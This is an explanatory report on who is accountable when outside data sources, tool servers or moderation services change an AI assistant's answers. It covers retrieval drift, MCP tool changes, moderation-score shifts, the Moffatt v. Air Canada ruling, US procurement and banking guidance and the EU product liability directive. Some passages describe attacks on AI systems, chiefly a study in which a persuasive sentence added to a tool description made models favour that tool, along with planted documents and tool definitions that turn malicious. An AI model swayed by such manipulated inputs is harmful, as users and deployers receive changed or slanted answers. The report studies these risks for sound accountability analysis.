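# Who is responsible when a third-party data source changes an AI system's behaviour

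## How outside sources shape what an AI system says

Most AI systems that answer questions for the public combine a model with other parts. The model is a large language model, a program that writes the text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a developer fixed in training. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to serve its customers, patients, readers or citizens, usually adds other parts, such as documents for the model to consult, software it can call for data, and a filter that checks its drafts. Outside companies own many of these parts. *Source* means both the outside party that supplies such a part and the part itself. When a source changes, the system may answer the same question differently, even though the model is unchanged and the deployer has done nothing.

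Health care has many examples of outside sources shaping an AI system's answers. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) cites a March 2026 Kaiser Family Foundation poll which found that about 32% of US adults turn to AI chatbots for health information or advice. PatientGPT, a hospital group's chatbot, explains lab results and answers questions from the patient's own record. Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, uses an outside provider's language model and pairs each patient's question with its own triage protocols and national nursing guidelines. In New Brunswick, Canada, two health networks added AI answers to the same patient app in October 2026 but drew on different material. EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* reports that Horizon's version uses the education library of the app's vendor, SeamlessMD,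 while Vitalité says its answers cite resources that clinical teams approved. If SeamlessMD rewrites a leaflet, Horizon's patients may therefore get a different answer. Whether this could also happen at Vitalité depends on who may edit a resource after it is approved.

### One question through a clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant with every kind of outside part, and a patient who takes an antidepressant asks it how much paracetamol is too much. The clinic's software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives the model a drug-interaction checker it can call. The model writes a draft from the passages and the checker's reply. Another company's service scores the draft for harm, and the clinic's code then shows it to the patient or blocks it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes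 a similar path in eight stages for applications in general. The middle stages can repeat, so a single question may trigger several searches and tool calls.

When a patient's question arrives, the clinic owns the app and the standing instructions sent to the model with the question, which is nearly everything involved at that point. If those instructions change, someone at the clinic changed them. Ownership is less clear in the steps that follow.

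### The documents

*Retrieval* means looking up documents when a question arrives and giving them to the model to answer from. The collection it searches is the *corpus*. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper about planted documents, writes the process as

$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

where *q* is the question, *K* the corpus, *R_k* the search step that picks the *k* passages closest to the question, *G* the model and *a* the answer. (Software usually turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers and measures closeness between those.) Hold *G* fixed, and *a* can still move whenever *K* or *R* moves. People build systems this way on purpose: a clinic can replace an out-of-date leaflet without paying anybody to retrain a model.

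Suppose the clinic's corpus mixes its own leaflets with a publisher's library and some government pages, and the search gives the model the three top-ranked passages. If the publisher edits its paracetamol page to lower the maximum dose it recommends for heavy drinkers, the assistant will probably start giving the lower figure. If the publisher deletes the page, the model will receive the passage that had ranked fourth instead.

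Adding a page can do the same damage as deleting one, and the addition is easier to overlook. If a model receives only the top three passages and a new general article about painkillers ranks second, the passage that used to rank third drops to fourth. The model never sees it, even though it remains unchanged in the corpus. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) tested this kind of growth with the model and instructions fixed, and found that answers can change even when their average quality barely does.

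Re-ranking can happen without any change to the documents. The company that supplies the search software may revise how it measures closeness, or, if the assistant searches the open web, a search engine may reorder its results for reasons unrelated to clinics. In the formula, *R* changes while *K* stays the same. Zhang and colleagues list a refreshed search index among the causes of what they call model drift, a slightly unfortunate name because the model itself may not have changed.

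### The tools

A *tool API* is an interface through which an AI system calls another company's software for data or actions, such as the drug-interaction checker. The common standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under its specification, the program that offers the tools, called a server, publishes a definition of each one. The definition includes a unique name and a schema for the expected inputs, and may also include a plain-language description and a schema for the outputs. The model reads the definition, decides whether to call the tool, and fills in the inputs. The list of tools may change, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that servers notify subscribed clients when it does.

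Rewording a tool's description can greatly change how often a model uses it, because the model has little other information about the tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did exactly the same thing and edited the description of only one. They added a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B each used the edited tool more than seven times as often as the other. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, since the models also favoured whichever tool came first. Those models are now old, and the ratio may well be smaller for current ones.

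The clinic's problem is likely to be milder than a rigged choice between two identical tools. If the vendor changes the checker's description from "checks any two medicines for interactions" to "checks prescription medicines for interactions", the model may stop calling it for paracetamol, which is sold without a prescription, and answer on its own.

A tool's replies can also change while its definition stays the same. The vendor might reclassify a pair of drugs from "moderate" risk to "minor", and the draft would lose its warning. *ProbeID* (2026) looked for such changes by repeating the same tool calls over 77 days. Some services stayed constant, some fluctuated within a band, and some diverged. One diverging case scored 0.10 after a day, reached the maximum of 1.00 by day 55 and stayed there. The raw count at the end was ten drifting tools, but the paper excludes three of them, one because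 the change was on the measuring machine and not in the server.

An outside source can also change what a tool call does by changing the default for a setting the call leaves out. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of the MCP server of GitHub, a company that hosts software projects in "repositories". If a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The newer default is safer, so the danger is to anyone whose call was written for the new version but reaches a server running the old one. Calls that explicitly asked for a private repository got one in both versions. The paper also finds that releases with matching tool definitions can differ in this way, so reading the definition doesn't protect against the problem. A medical equivalent would be a checker that begins to assume the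 patient is an adult whenever a call gives no age.

Tools change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address at some point. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Rewritten descriptions account for most of that share (36.4% of the servers had one), and many of them must be harmless. These descriptions also cover the server as a whole. The registry does not record the tool definitions that the model reads, so the study could not count changes to those.

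*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual tools through the published histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. But these histories come from packages that a deployer can install, and a clinic that runs its own copy can keep using an old version. If the checker runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor decides when the clinic gets the new behaviour.

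### The moderation service

A *moderation service* scores or labels text or images for harm so that the caller can block or allow them. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, offers one for free. For each category, such as harassment or self-harm, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for its model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. The scores arrive after the draft is complete, and the deployer writes the rule that turns them into a decision. OpenAI advises deployers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic verdict. It also warns that even a refusal or a careful reply can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. A good answer about paracetamol overdose could therefore be flagged.

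OpenAI tells deployers in its documentation that it plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and that policies that rely on those scores "may need recalibration over time".

Here is how that plays out, with invented numbers. The clinic blocks every draft that scores 0.80 or more for self-harm. One night the vendor updates its model and every score rises by 0.05. A draft that used to score *s* now scores *s* + 0.05, so the clinic's rule catches every draft with an old score of 0.75 or above. It caught those at 0.80 and above already. The newly blocked drafts are the ones whose old scores lay between 0.75 and 0.80, and if 4% of all drafts fell in that band, the clinic now blocks an extra 4% of its drafts. No line of its code has changed. For a threshold *t* and a rise of *δ*,

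$$\text{extra share blocked} = P(t - \delta \le s < t)$$

so the effect depends on how many drafts crowd just below the line, and the size of the shift tells you little by itself. Note that the 4% is a share of all drafts. If the clinic used to block 1% of them, it now blocks 5%, or five times as many, and the extra ones are mostly answers on delicate subjects, because those are the drafts that score in the high 0.70s for self-harm. A fall in scores would do the opposite and let through drafts that the clinic meant to stop.

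Real updates don't raise every score by the same amount. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. It is run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took nearly 100,000 short texts that researchers had scored before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. With a cut-off of 0.5 both times, the number of texts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%.) Around 10,000 texts fell below the cut-off and 232 rose above it, so the update can't have changed every score by the same amount.

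Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute this to silent retraining. Jigsaw did not let users stay on a fixed version or publish a log of changes. It announced updates only in an online group, and acknowledged that it could not cover all of them there. They also say the retraining was warranted, because slurs and coded language keep evolving and a scorer that never changed would have become steadily less accurate.

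A source can also shut down. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. After that, a deployer that still relies on the API will have no score to compare with its threshold, and the system's error handling will determine whether unscored drafts are sent or held.

### Which changes matter

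This report is concerned with changes in *values-relevant behaviour*, which is what a system says, refuses or recommends on contested or safety-relevant matters. Examples include whether the clinic's assistant will state a maximum dose and how it describes the options to somebody with an unwanted pregnancy. Routine updates don't count, so if the clinic changes its Saturday hours, the assistant should simply give the new ones. Missing warnings and blocked answers do count. Refusals are easy to overlook because the patient sees only that the assistant would not help, and may assume that this is the clinic's policy.

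A *quiet change* is a change in a source that reaches the system without anyone notifying the people who run or use it. Such a change can be harmless or even helpful, as when a publisher corrects a dangerous error in a leaflet without telling anyone. Kraishan found 370 servers whose network address had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and considers most of these moves routine migrations. But neither the registry nor the software that connects to the server can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

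### Who the parties are, and what they might owe

The clinic is the deployer. The document publisher, the search company, the owner of the interaction checker and the moderation vendor are sources. The *model developer* is the company that trained the underlying model. The *manufacturer* is whoever makes the AI system or sells it under its own name, whether or not it trained the model. If the clinic bought its assistant from a software firm, that firm is the manufacturer. If the clinic's own staff put the parts together, the clinic is both manufacturer and deployer. The patient usually deals with the clinic and has never heard of the others.

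One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains models, runs a chatbot and supplies moderation scores, so in a given clinic it might be both model developer and source. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. It calls a party *upstream* if it provides something that materially enables another party's AI work, and calls the recipient *downstream*. It argues that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce a system, and that poor documentation of the links makes this harder to sort out. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) adds that a tool's definition can become malicious after people have come to trust it, so knowing the parties at the time of purchase is not enough.

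*Accountability* is the duty to explain a behaviour, correct it and bear consequences for it. *Liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is one part of accountability. Suppose the moderation update makes the clinic's assistant withhold its overdose advice for three weeks, but every patient who asks happens to phone a pharmacist instead. Nobody owes compensation because nobody was harmed, but the patients can still fairly ask what happened and expect somebody to fix it.

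The duties can also fall on different parties. Perhaps only the vendor can explain why the scores rose, while the clinic can adjust its threshold the same afternoon. A court might order either of them, or the manufacturer, to compensate any patient who was harmed. So a good argument that one party should pay does not settle who should explain the problem or fix it.

There are four competing views on who should have these duties. The first is that the deployer should, because it chose the sources, offers the answers as its own service and can switch the assistant off. The second is that the manufacturer should, because it designed a product whose behaviour other companies can alter and could have built in protection against that. The third is that the source should, because it made the change, knew about it first and could have given notice. The fourth is that responsibility should be divided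 along the supply chain, with each party responsible for the part it controls.

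## The case for holding the deployer responsible

The patient in the paracetamol example asked the clinic a question and got an answer with the clinic's name on it. On the first of the four views, that is enough to make the clinic responsible. A publisher may have edited a page or a vendor may have downgraded a warning, but the patient has no contract with either. If the clinic could refuse responsibility for its sources, the patient would have to work out which of half a dozen companies had changed something before anyone owed them an explanation. The clinic can find this out much more easily because it chose those companies.

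On this view, the clinic can be responsible even if it didn't cause the change, and the other parties can still be responsible too. The clinic may try to recover its money from the vendor afterwards, but the patient does not have to wait for the two companies to resolve that dispute.

### The Downstream Principle

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. In this theory, an *agent* is any independent actor, such as a person, a company or a program, and a *promise* is an agent's announcement of what it intends to do. A promise need not be in words. For example, the shape and position of a door handle count as a promise that it will open the door.

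The argument starts from the premise that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another, because each controls only its own conduct. The clinic can't promise that the drug-interaction checker will keep rating a pair of drugs as a moderate risk; only the checker's vendor can. The vendor can't promise that the clinic will pass the rating on to patients.

An offer does not compel anyone to accept it. The receiver may refuse it, accept part of it, or accept the same service from several suppliers in case one fails. Burgess compares the receiver to someone catching a ball, who can always drop it, although people tend to think that the thrower decides where the ball ends up.

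The receiver is responsible for using what a supplier sends, because it goes no further unless the receiver accepts it. Each party in a chain makes this choice about what it gets from the party before, so the last party to choose has the most power. This is the Downstream Principle. Burgess expects attempts to push the blame back up the chain to end in "frustration and conflict".

Burgess applies the principle to an AI system much like the clinic's. A coordinating program sends a request to a language model, which recommends some tool calls. The program decides whether to make those calls, then accepts or rejects the results according to its own policies. Suppose the checker starts rating a pair of drugs "minor" instead of "moderate". The vendor is responsible for sending that reply and the clinic's program for accepting it. If the program has no rule for rejecting a reply, that was also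 the clinic's choice. Burgess applies the same reasoning even to a tool that falsifies its results, and holds the program's owner ultimately responsible.

On this account, the clinic still consents to the checker's replies after an unannounced change, because its program accepts each reply separately and could reject any of them.

In practice, though, the freedom to refuse a reply is of little use without a reason to do so. "Minor" is a valid reply, and the program can't determine from the word alone that last week's rating was higher, or which of the two is right. Burgess's remedy is redundancy. The clinic could subscribe to two checkers and show the more serious of their ratings, so that a downgrade by one vendor would not remove the warning. It would then pay for two subscriptions and show its patients more needless warnings, and it would gain nothing if both vendors took their ratings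 from the same drug database.

A bigger problem is that the patient, not the clinic, is the last party in the chain. Burgess accepts this, saying that the AI agent has to shield the end user from harm but that the end user has "the final responsibility" for using the service in the first place. Stopping responsibility at the clinic therefore requires a further reason. The natural one is that patients can't inspect or replace the sources, but a small clinic can't inspect much of its supply chain either. The clinic can, however, select its suppliers, which the patient can't do. This is a good reason to hold the clinic responsible for choosing a bad source, but a weaker one when a good source later changed.

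Burgess also holds suppliers responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make their best effort to do what they advertised. Evidence of negligence on either side can change how responsibility is divided. The principle is an account of causes, and Burgess treats how a society should do justice as a separate question.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known legal decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 (Canadian),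 applied in time and did not get the lower fare. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which covered the $650.88 difference in fares plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was part of the website, and that it should have been obvious to the airline "that it is responsible for all the information on its website".

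*Moffatt* supports the view that the deployer must answer to the customer, but it gives less support when a source changes unannounced. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care and negligently gave out false or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had the right rule on one of its pages and the wrong one in its chatbot, so it was easy to find the company careless. A clinic whose publisher edited a leaflet last night could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and it might well be right. *Moffatt* imposes only a duty to take reasonable care, which is much lighter than a duty to answer for every wrong answer.

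Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the question of an outside supplier never came up. In an email titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent to a discussion list five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, which seems fair.

### Banks and their suppliers

Bank supervisors in the United States have a firmer rule. In June 2023 the three federal banking agencies issued guidance on third-party relationships, under which a bank that hands work to an outside company remains as responsible for safe and lawful results as if its own staff had done the work. The agencies expect the bank to vet the supplier, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the supplier's work and plan for ending the relationship. The Federal Reserve still listed the guidance in February 2026, and the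 Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) describes banks as relying on it.

So a bank whose vendor changed a tool overnight can't offer the change to its supervisor as an excuse. But the guidance covers business arrangements, and a public web page that a bank's assistant searches may not involve one. The guidance also lacks the force of law, and it concerns what the bank owes its supervisor, not what it owes a customer who got a bad answer.

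On April 17, 2026, the same agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new guidance discusses how banks should validate products they buy from vendors, but ICBA's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026), a bankers' association's notice, adds that it sets no enforceable standards. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) points out that it also excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can therefore consult the guidance on how to validate a conventional credit-scoring model it buys, but for a chatbot it has to rely on the general rule that it remains responsible.

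### What the US government asks of its contractors

A federal agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens is the deployer. Its purchasing rules, which have changed twice in a year, determine what it can demand of the contractor that sold it the system.

The first change came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to write two principles into every new contract for a language model. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, and it must be neutral and nonpartisan.

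The memorandum has no explicit rule about outside documents or tools, and its closest provisions concern disclosure. An agency may ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose any filters, moderation or standing instructions it has added, and should consider asking for an updated disclosure when the vendor integrates a new component. A moderation service that retrains its model is not a new component, so the vendor might have no change to disclose.

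The penalty is more useful to the deployer. An agency may terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, and the memorandum makes no exception for breaches that began with a third party. If a vendor's answers become slanted because a publisher rewrote its pages, the vendor must still correct them, but it does not have to guarantee that they will never slant. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms matter here. If the vendor does the testing, the agency may never learn that anything needs correcting.

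The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing programmes for the government, at first went much further. Its March 2026 draft of a standard AI clause made a contractor responsible for every company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system in the supply chain, even if that company was not a subcontractor. This was close to the strongest form of the deployer view, with the contractor in the deployer's place. The June draft replaced the single category with four roles, each with its own duties, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, still objected that contractors can answer only for what they control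 and cannot guarantee that a model is neutral.

The clause has been in force since October 19, 2026. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. This is a weaker duty than in the March draft, which made contractors responsible for the result.

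The clause binds other companies in the chain only if they handle government data. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier to the contract that processes, transmits or handles such data. A moderation service that reads every draft answer would probably meet that definition, but a publisher whose pages the assistant looks up probably would not, since it may never receive anything from the agency. The publisher's edits can still change what citizens read. The definition makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but it leaves out suppliers that only send material in.

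A separate, more relevant duty requires the contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, or that weakens safety guardrails. As Will describes it, the duty depends on the effect of the change, so it seems to cover a change that began with a supplier, though the contractor can report only what it has noticed. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that in June GSA asked for comments on model changes that covertly affect outputs while the contracting company stays the same, so officials evidently had something similar in mind.

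The government also keeps the right to suspend the model's use at any time and to test the model itself, and it may test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. A contractor would also have trouble guarding against such content.

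Together, the federal rules require contractors to report and correct harmful changes, whoever caused them, but do not make contractors guarantee what their sources will send.

### A clinic is not a government

A federal agency can suspend a product and expect the seller to care, but a clinic with four doctors has less leverage. The clinic also can't inspect the index behind a search service, so it won't know when a passage has dropped out of the results. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

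The contractors' objection to GSA applies more strongly to the clinic, and it is close to Burgess's own starting point, that nobody can make promises for another party. On that view, it seems unfair to hold the clinic to a promise about its publisher's pages. Burgess would answer that the clinic can still make a promise about its own conduct, which is to check what comes in and to stop using a source that fails. That promise is sensible, and it makes the clinic answer for its checking and not for the change itself, which is roughly its position under *Moffatt*.

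Some people would still prefer the stricter rule, in which the clinic pays for the harm however careful it was. Their best argument is about incentives. Let *B* be what the assistant is worth to the clinic in a year, *c* the cost of checking its sources, *p* the yearly chance that a changed source leads to a harm the clinic must pay for, and *L* the size of the payment. Under the strict rule the clinic gains from deploying only if

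$$B > c + pL$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant is worth $60,000, the checks cost $15,000 and the payment would be $2 million. If *p* is 1%, the checks and the expected payment total $35,000, so the clinic should go ahead. If *p* is 4%, they total $95,000, so it should not. If somebody else bore the cost of the harm, the clinic would go ahead in both cases.

However, the clinic has no good way to tell whether the risk is 1% or 4%, because that depends on how often its sources change and how badly, which other companies know better. Checking also doesn't cost a small organisation much less than a large one. A hospital group with fifty times as many patients might pay little more than the clinic to check the same leaflets, so a strict rule favours large deployers. A defender of the rule can reply that a clinic that can't estimate the risk to its patients ought to be cautious.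 That reply is strong when the assistant answers questions about overdoses, but weaker when it mostly explains how to book a blood test.

### Terms that pass the risk on

In theory, the clinic compensates the patient and then recovers the money from the supplier that caused the harm, but the supplier's contract may prevent that. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools and found that providers consistently gave users rights in the tool's output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Two of the tools, Replit and Cursor, also require users to cover certain claims or losses that fall on the company. Anthropic limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but not if they disabled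 or ignored its safety features.

Anthropic's limit comes from its consumer terms, and a clinic would probably sign a business agreement with different figures. But under any similar cap, a clinic that had paid a patient $2 million would recover very little. It would bear most of the loss because its supplier wrote the contract, regardless of who could best have prevented the harm.

A clinic might do the same to its patients, with a notice that they use the assistant at their own risk. *Moffatt* does not settle whether that would work. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers found the defence unproven. A company that does submit its terms may do better. If these notices were generally valid, patients would bear the risk instead of the deployer, so the deployer view depends on laws that limit such notices. British law,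 for example, does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

In November 2026 five American banks, including JPMorgan, Citibank and Bank of America, changed their terms so that a customer who authorises an AI agent to use an account is responsible for the agent's mistakes, according to Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026), a Spanish news report. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) links the warnings to tighter rules on third-party access to accounts. The changes concern agents that customers bring to the bank, not assistants that the bank runs.

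That makes the customer the one who resembles the clinic, since the customer picked the agent and let it in. Burgess's principle, whose main idea is that whoever accepts an input answers for using it, would also hold the customer responsible. That idea doesn't support a notice that shifts the risk to a patient who has never heard of the clinic's leaflet publisher, because the patient made no such choice.

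### What a deployer can still do

A deployer that cannot inspect a source can choose not to use it. The clinic could drop web search and give its assistant a fixed set of leaflets that its own staff have approved and stored. It could also run its own copy of a tool, if the vendor allows that, and update it only after testing. Large companies refuse outside inputs too. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). However, a fixed copy misses good changes as well as bad ones. If the publisher corrects a dangerous dose, the clinic's patients will keep seeing the old one until someone at the clinic notices.

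Restricting the assistant's topics is cheaper. It could pass every question about doses to a nurse and handle only opening hours and appointment letters. The system would have to recognise questions about doses, and if the clinic buys an outside service for this, it adds another source that can change.

With insurance, a clinic would pay a known premium instead of risking an unknown loss. An insurer that covers hundreds of clinics is also more likely to be able to estimate *p* than any one of them, and it could require checks as a condition of cover. The patient would get compensation, but not an explanation or a corrected answer.

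The clinic can also decline to offer the assistant. This option is the strongest support for the deployer view, because nobody forced the clinic to take the risk. But declining also has drawbacks for patients. Some will phone a nurse instead, and others will ask a general chatbot that has no access to the clinic's leaflets.

All these options assume that the clinic decides how the assistant works. A clinic that bought a finished product may have had no say in which search service the product uses or whether anyone can freeze its sources. The software firm made those decisions before the clinic saw the product, and an injured patient may have a claim against that firm under the European Union's product liability rules.

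## The case for holding the manufacturer responsible

On the second of the four views, whoever controls the product should be liable for the harm it causes. If an AI assistant injures someone, the software firm that built it should pay, even if nobody can show that the firm was careless.

The main reason to hold the manufacturer responsible is that it controls the design. It can store last month's ratings and have the assistant pass a question to a nurse whenever a rating has dropped. It can pay for two checkers, or require the vendor by contract to announce changes a month ahead. A clinic can add little of this to a product it has already bought. Burgess would have the clinic promise to check incoming data, but the clinic can't do that if the product never displays the data.

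The manufacturer can also spread the cost. Suppose a firm sells its assistant to *n* clinics and spends *C* a year checking the sources for all of them. At each clinic there is a yearly chance *p* of a harm that costs *L*. To cover this, the firm has to raise each clinic's yearly price by

$$\frac{C}{n} + pL$$

In the earlier invented example, a clinic that spent $15,000 on its own checks and had a 1% chance of paying $2 million faced an expected yearly cost of $35,000. A manufacturer with 200 customers that spends $300,000 on checks would add $21,500 to each bill, made up of $1,500 for checks and $20,000 for expected liability. Each clinic would save on checks and replace a small chance of ruin with a fixed fee.

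This works well only if the harms happen independently. With 200 clinics and a 1% chance of harm at each per year, the firm can expect about two payments a year, or $4 million. But all 200 assistants call the same checker, so a bad update reaches every clinic on the same night. If the harms come all together or not at all, the average is still $4 million a year, but it comes as a $400 million bill once in a century, which a small software firm could not pay.

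Liability without fault is the more contested part of this view. Under a negligence rule like the one in *Moffatt*, a firm whose vendor changed a rating overnight would often owe nothing, and the injured patient would bear the loss. Supporters of no-fault liability regard compensation as a cost of doing business that the firm pays even when it has done nothing wrong, like the rent on its servers.

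### The European directive

The European Union has had no-fault liability for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces the 1985 rules. According to its preamble, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from December 9.

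Software counts as a product however the customer gets it, so the rules cover an assistant that runs on the firm's own servers. Information does not count as a product, which matters most when a patient wants to sue the data source itself. An assistant that was on the market before the new rules stays under the old ones, although a law firm's client note, Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), points out that a later substantial modification may bring it under the new ones. It is unclear whether a vendor's unannounced change could count as such a modification.

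The directive counts a clinic as a manufacturer if it develops an assistant for its own use. It also covers anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on a product, so a clinic that buys an assistant and offers it to patients purely under the clinic's name may take on a manufacturer's liability. The clinic would then be both deployer and manufacturer, so it would make little difference which of the two is held responsible. A clinic that openly passes on another firm's product is at most a distributor. It would be liable only if nobody could identify a responsible company in the EU and the clinic failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

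### Components and control

Two definitions in Article 4 bring outside sources into the directive. A *component* is any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it. A *related service*, which counts as a component, is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The preamble's examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which closely resembles a supply of drug-interaction ratings to a clinic's assistant. Internet access is not a related service, because it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable for network failures. But a product that becomes unsafe when the connection drops can still be defective.

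The manufacturer is liable for a component only if the component is within the *manufacturer's control*, a phrase with a broader meaning here than usual. The manufacturer has control if it connects the component itself, or if it authorises or consents to a third party connecting, supplying or updating it. The manufacturer doesn't have to be able to see what the third party sends. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app. Even if the owner has to download the app from another company's website, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker if the app is defective. The product as a whole also remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, which for an online assistant means as long as the service runs.

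A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a service. A firm could sell an assistant with no sources, let each clinic connect its own checker and document library, and argue that it controlled neither. The patient might still argue that the assistant was unsafe by design, because courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it. Even so, the rule gives firms a reason to leave the choice of sources to clinics, although firms are usually better at choosing them.

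### When a component changes after the sale

Under Article 8, a product's manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective component within its control. The component's manufacturer is liable too, and the patient may claim the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can also be liable.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from a related service, software or an update within the manufacturer's control. This is the directive's most important rule for unannounced changes, because the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the assistant was safe when sold or that the firm didn't know about the vendor's change.

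The firm can't reduce its payment by blaming the vendor either. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce it. Article 15 prevents the firm from limiting its liability to the patient by contract. A notice that patients use an assistant at their own risk would not work against a claim under the directive, although *Moffatt* left open whether such a notice could work.

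The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. This defence should rarely help with a changed rating, because anyone could discover the change by querying the checker about the same two drugs again.

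To hold the manufacturer liable for a bad answer, the patient must show damage, a defect and a causal link between them. In some circumstances a court will presume the defect or the link, such as when a firm fails to disclose evidence after the patient has presented a plausible claim. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. A warning label doesn't make an unsafe product safe, and releasing a better version doesn't prove that the old one was defective. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

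### A drug-interaction feed

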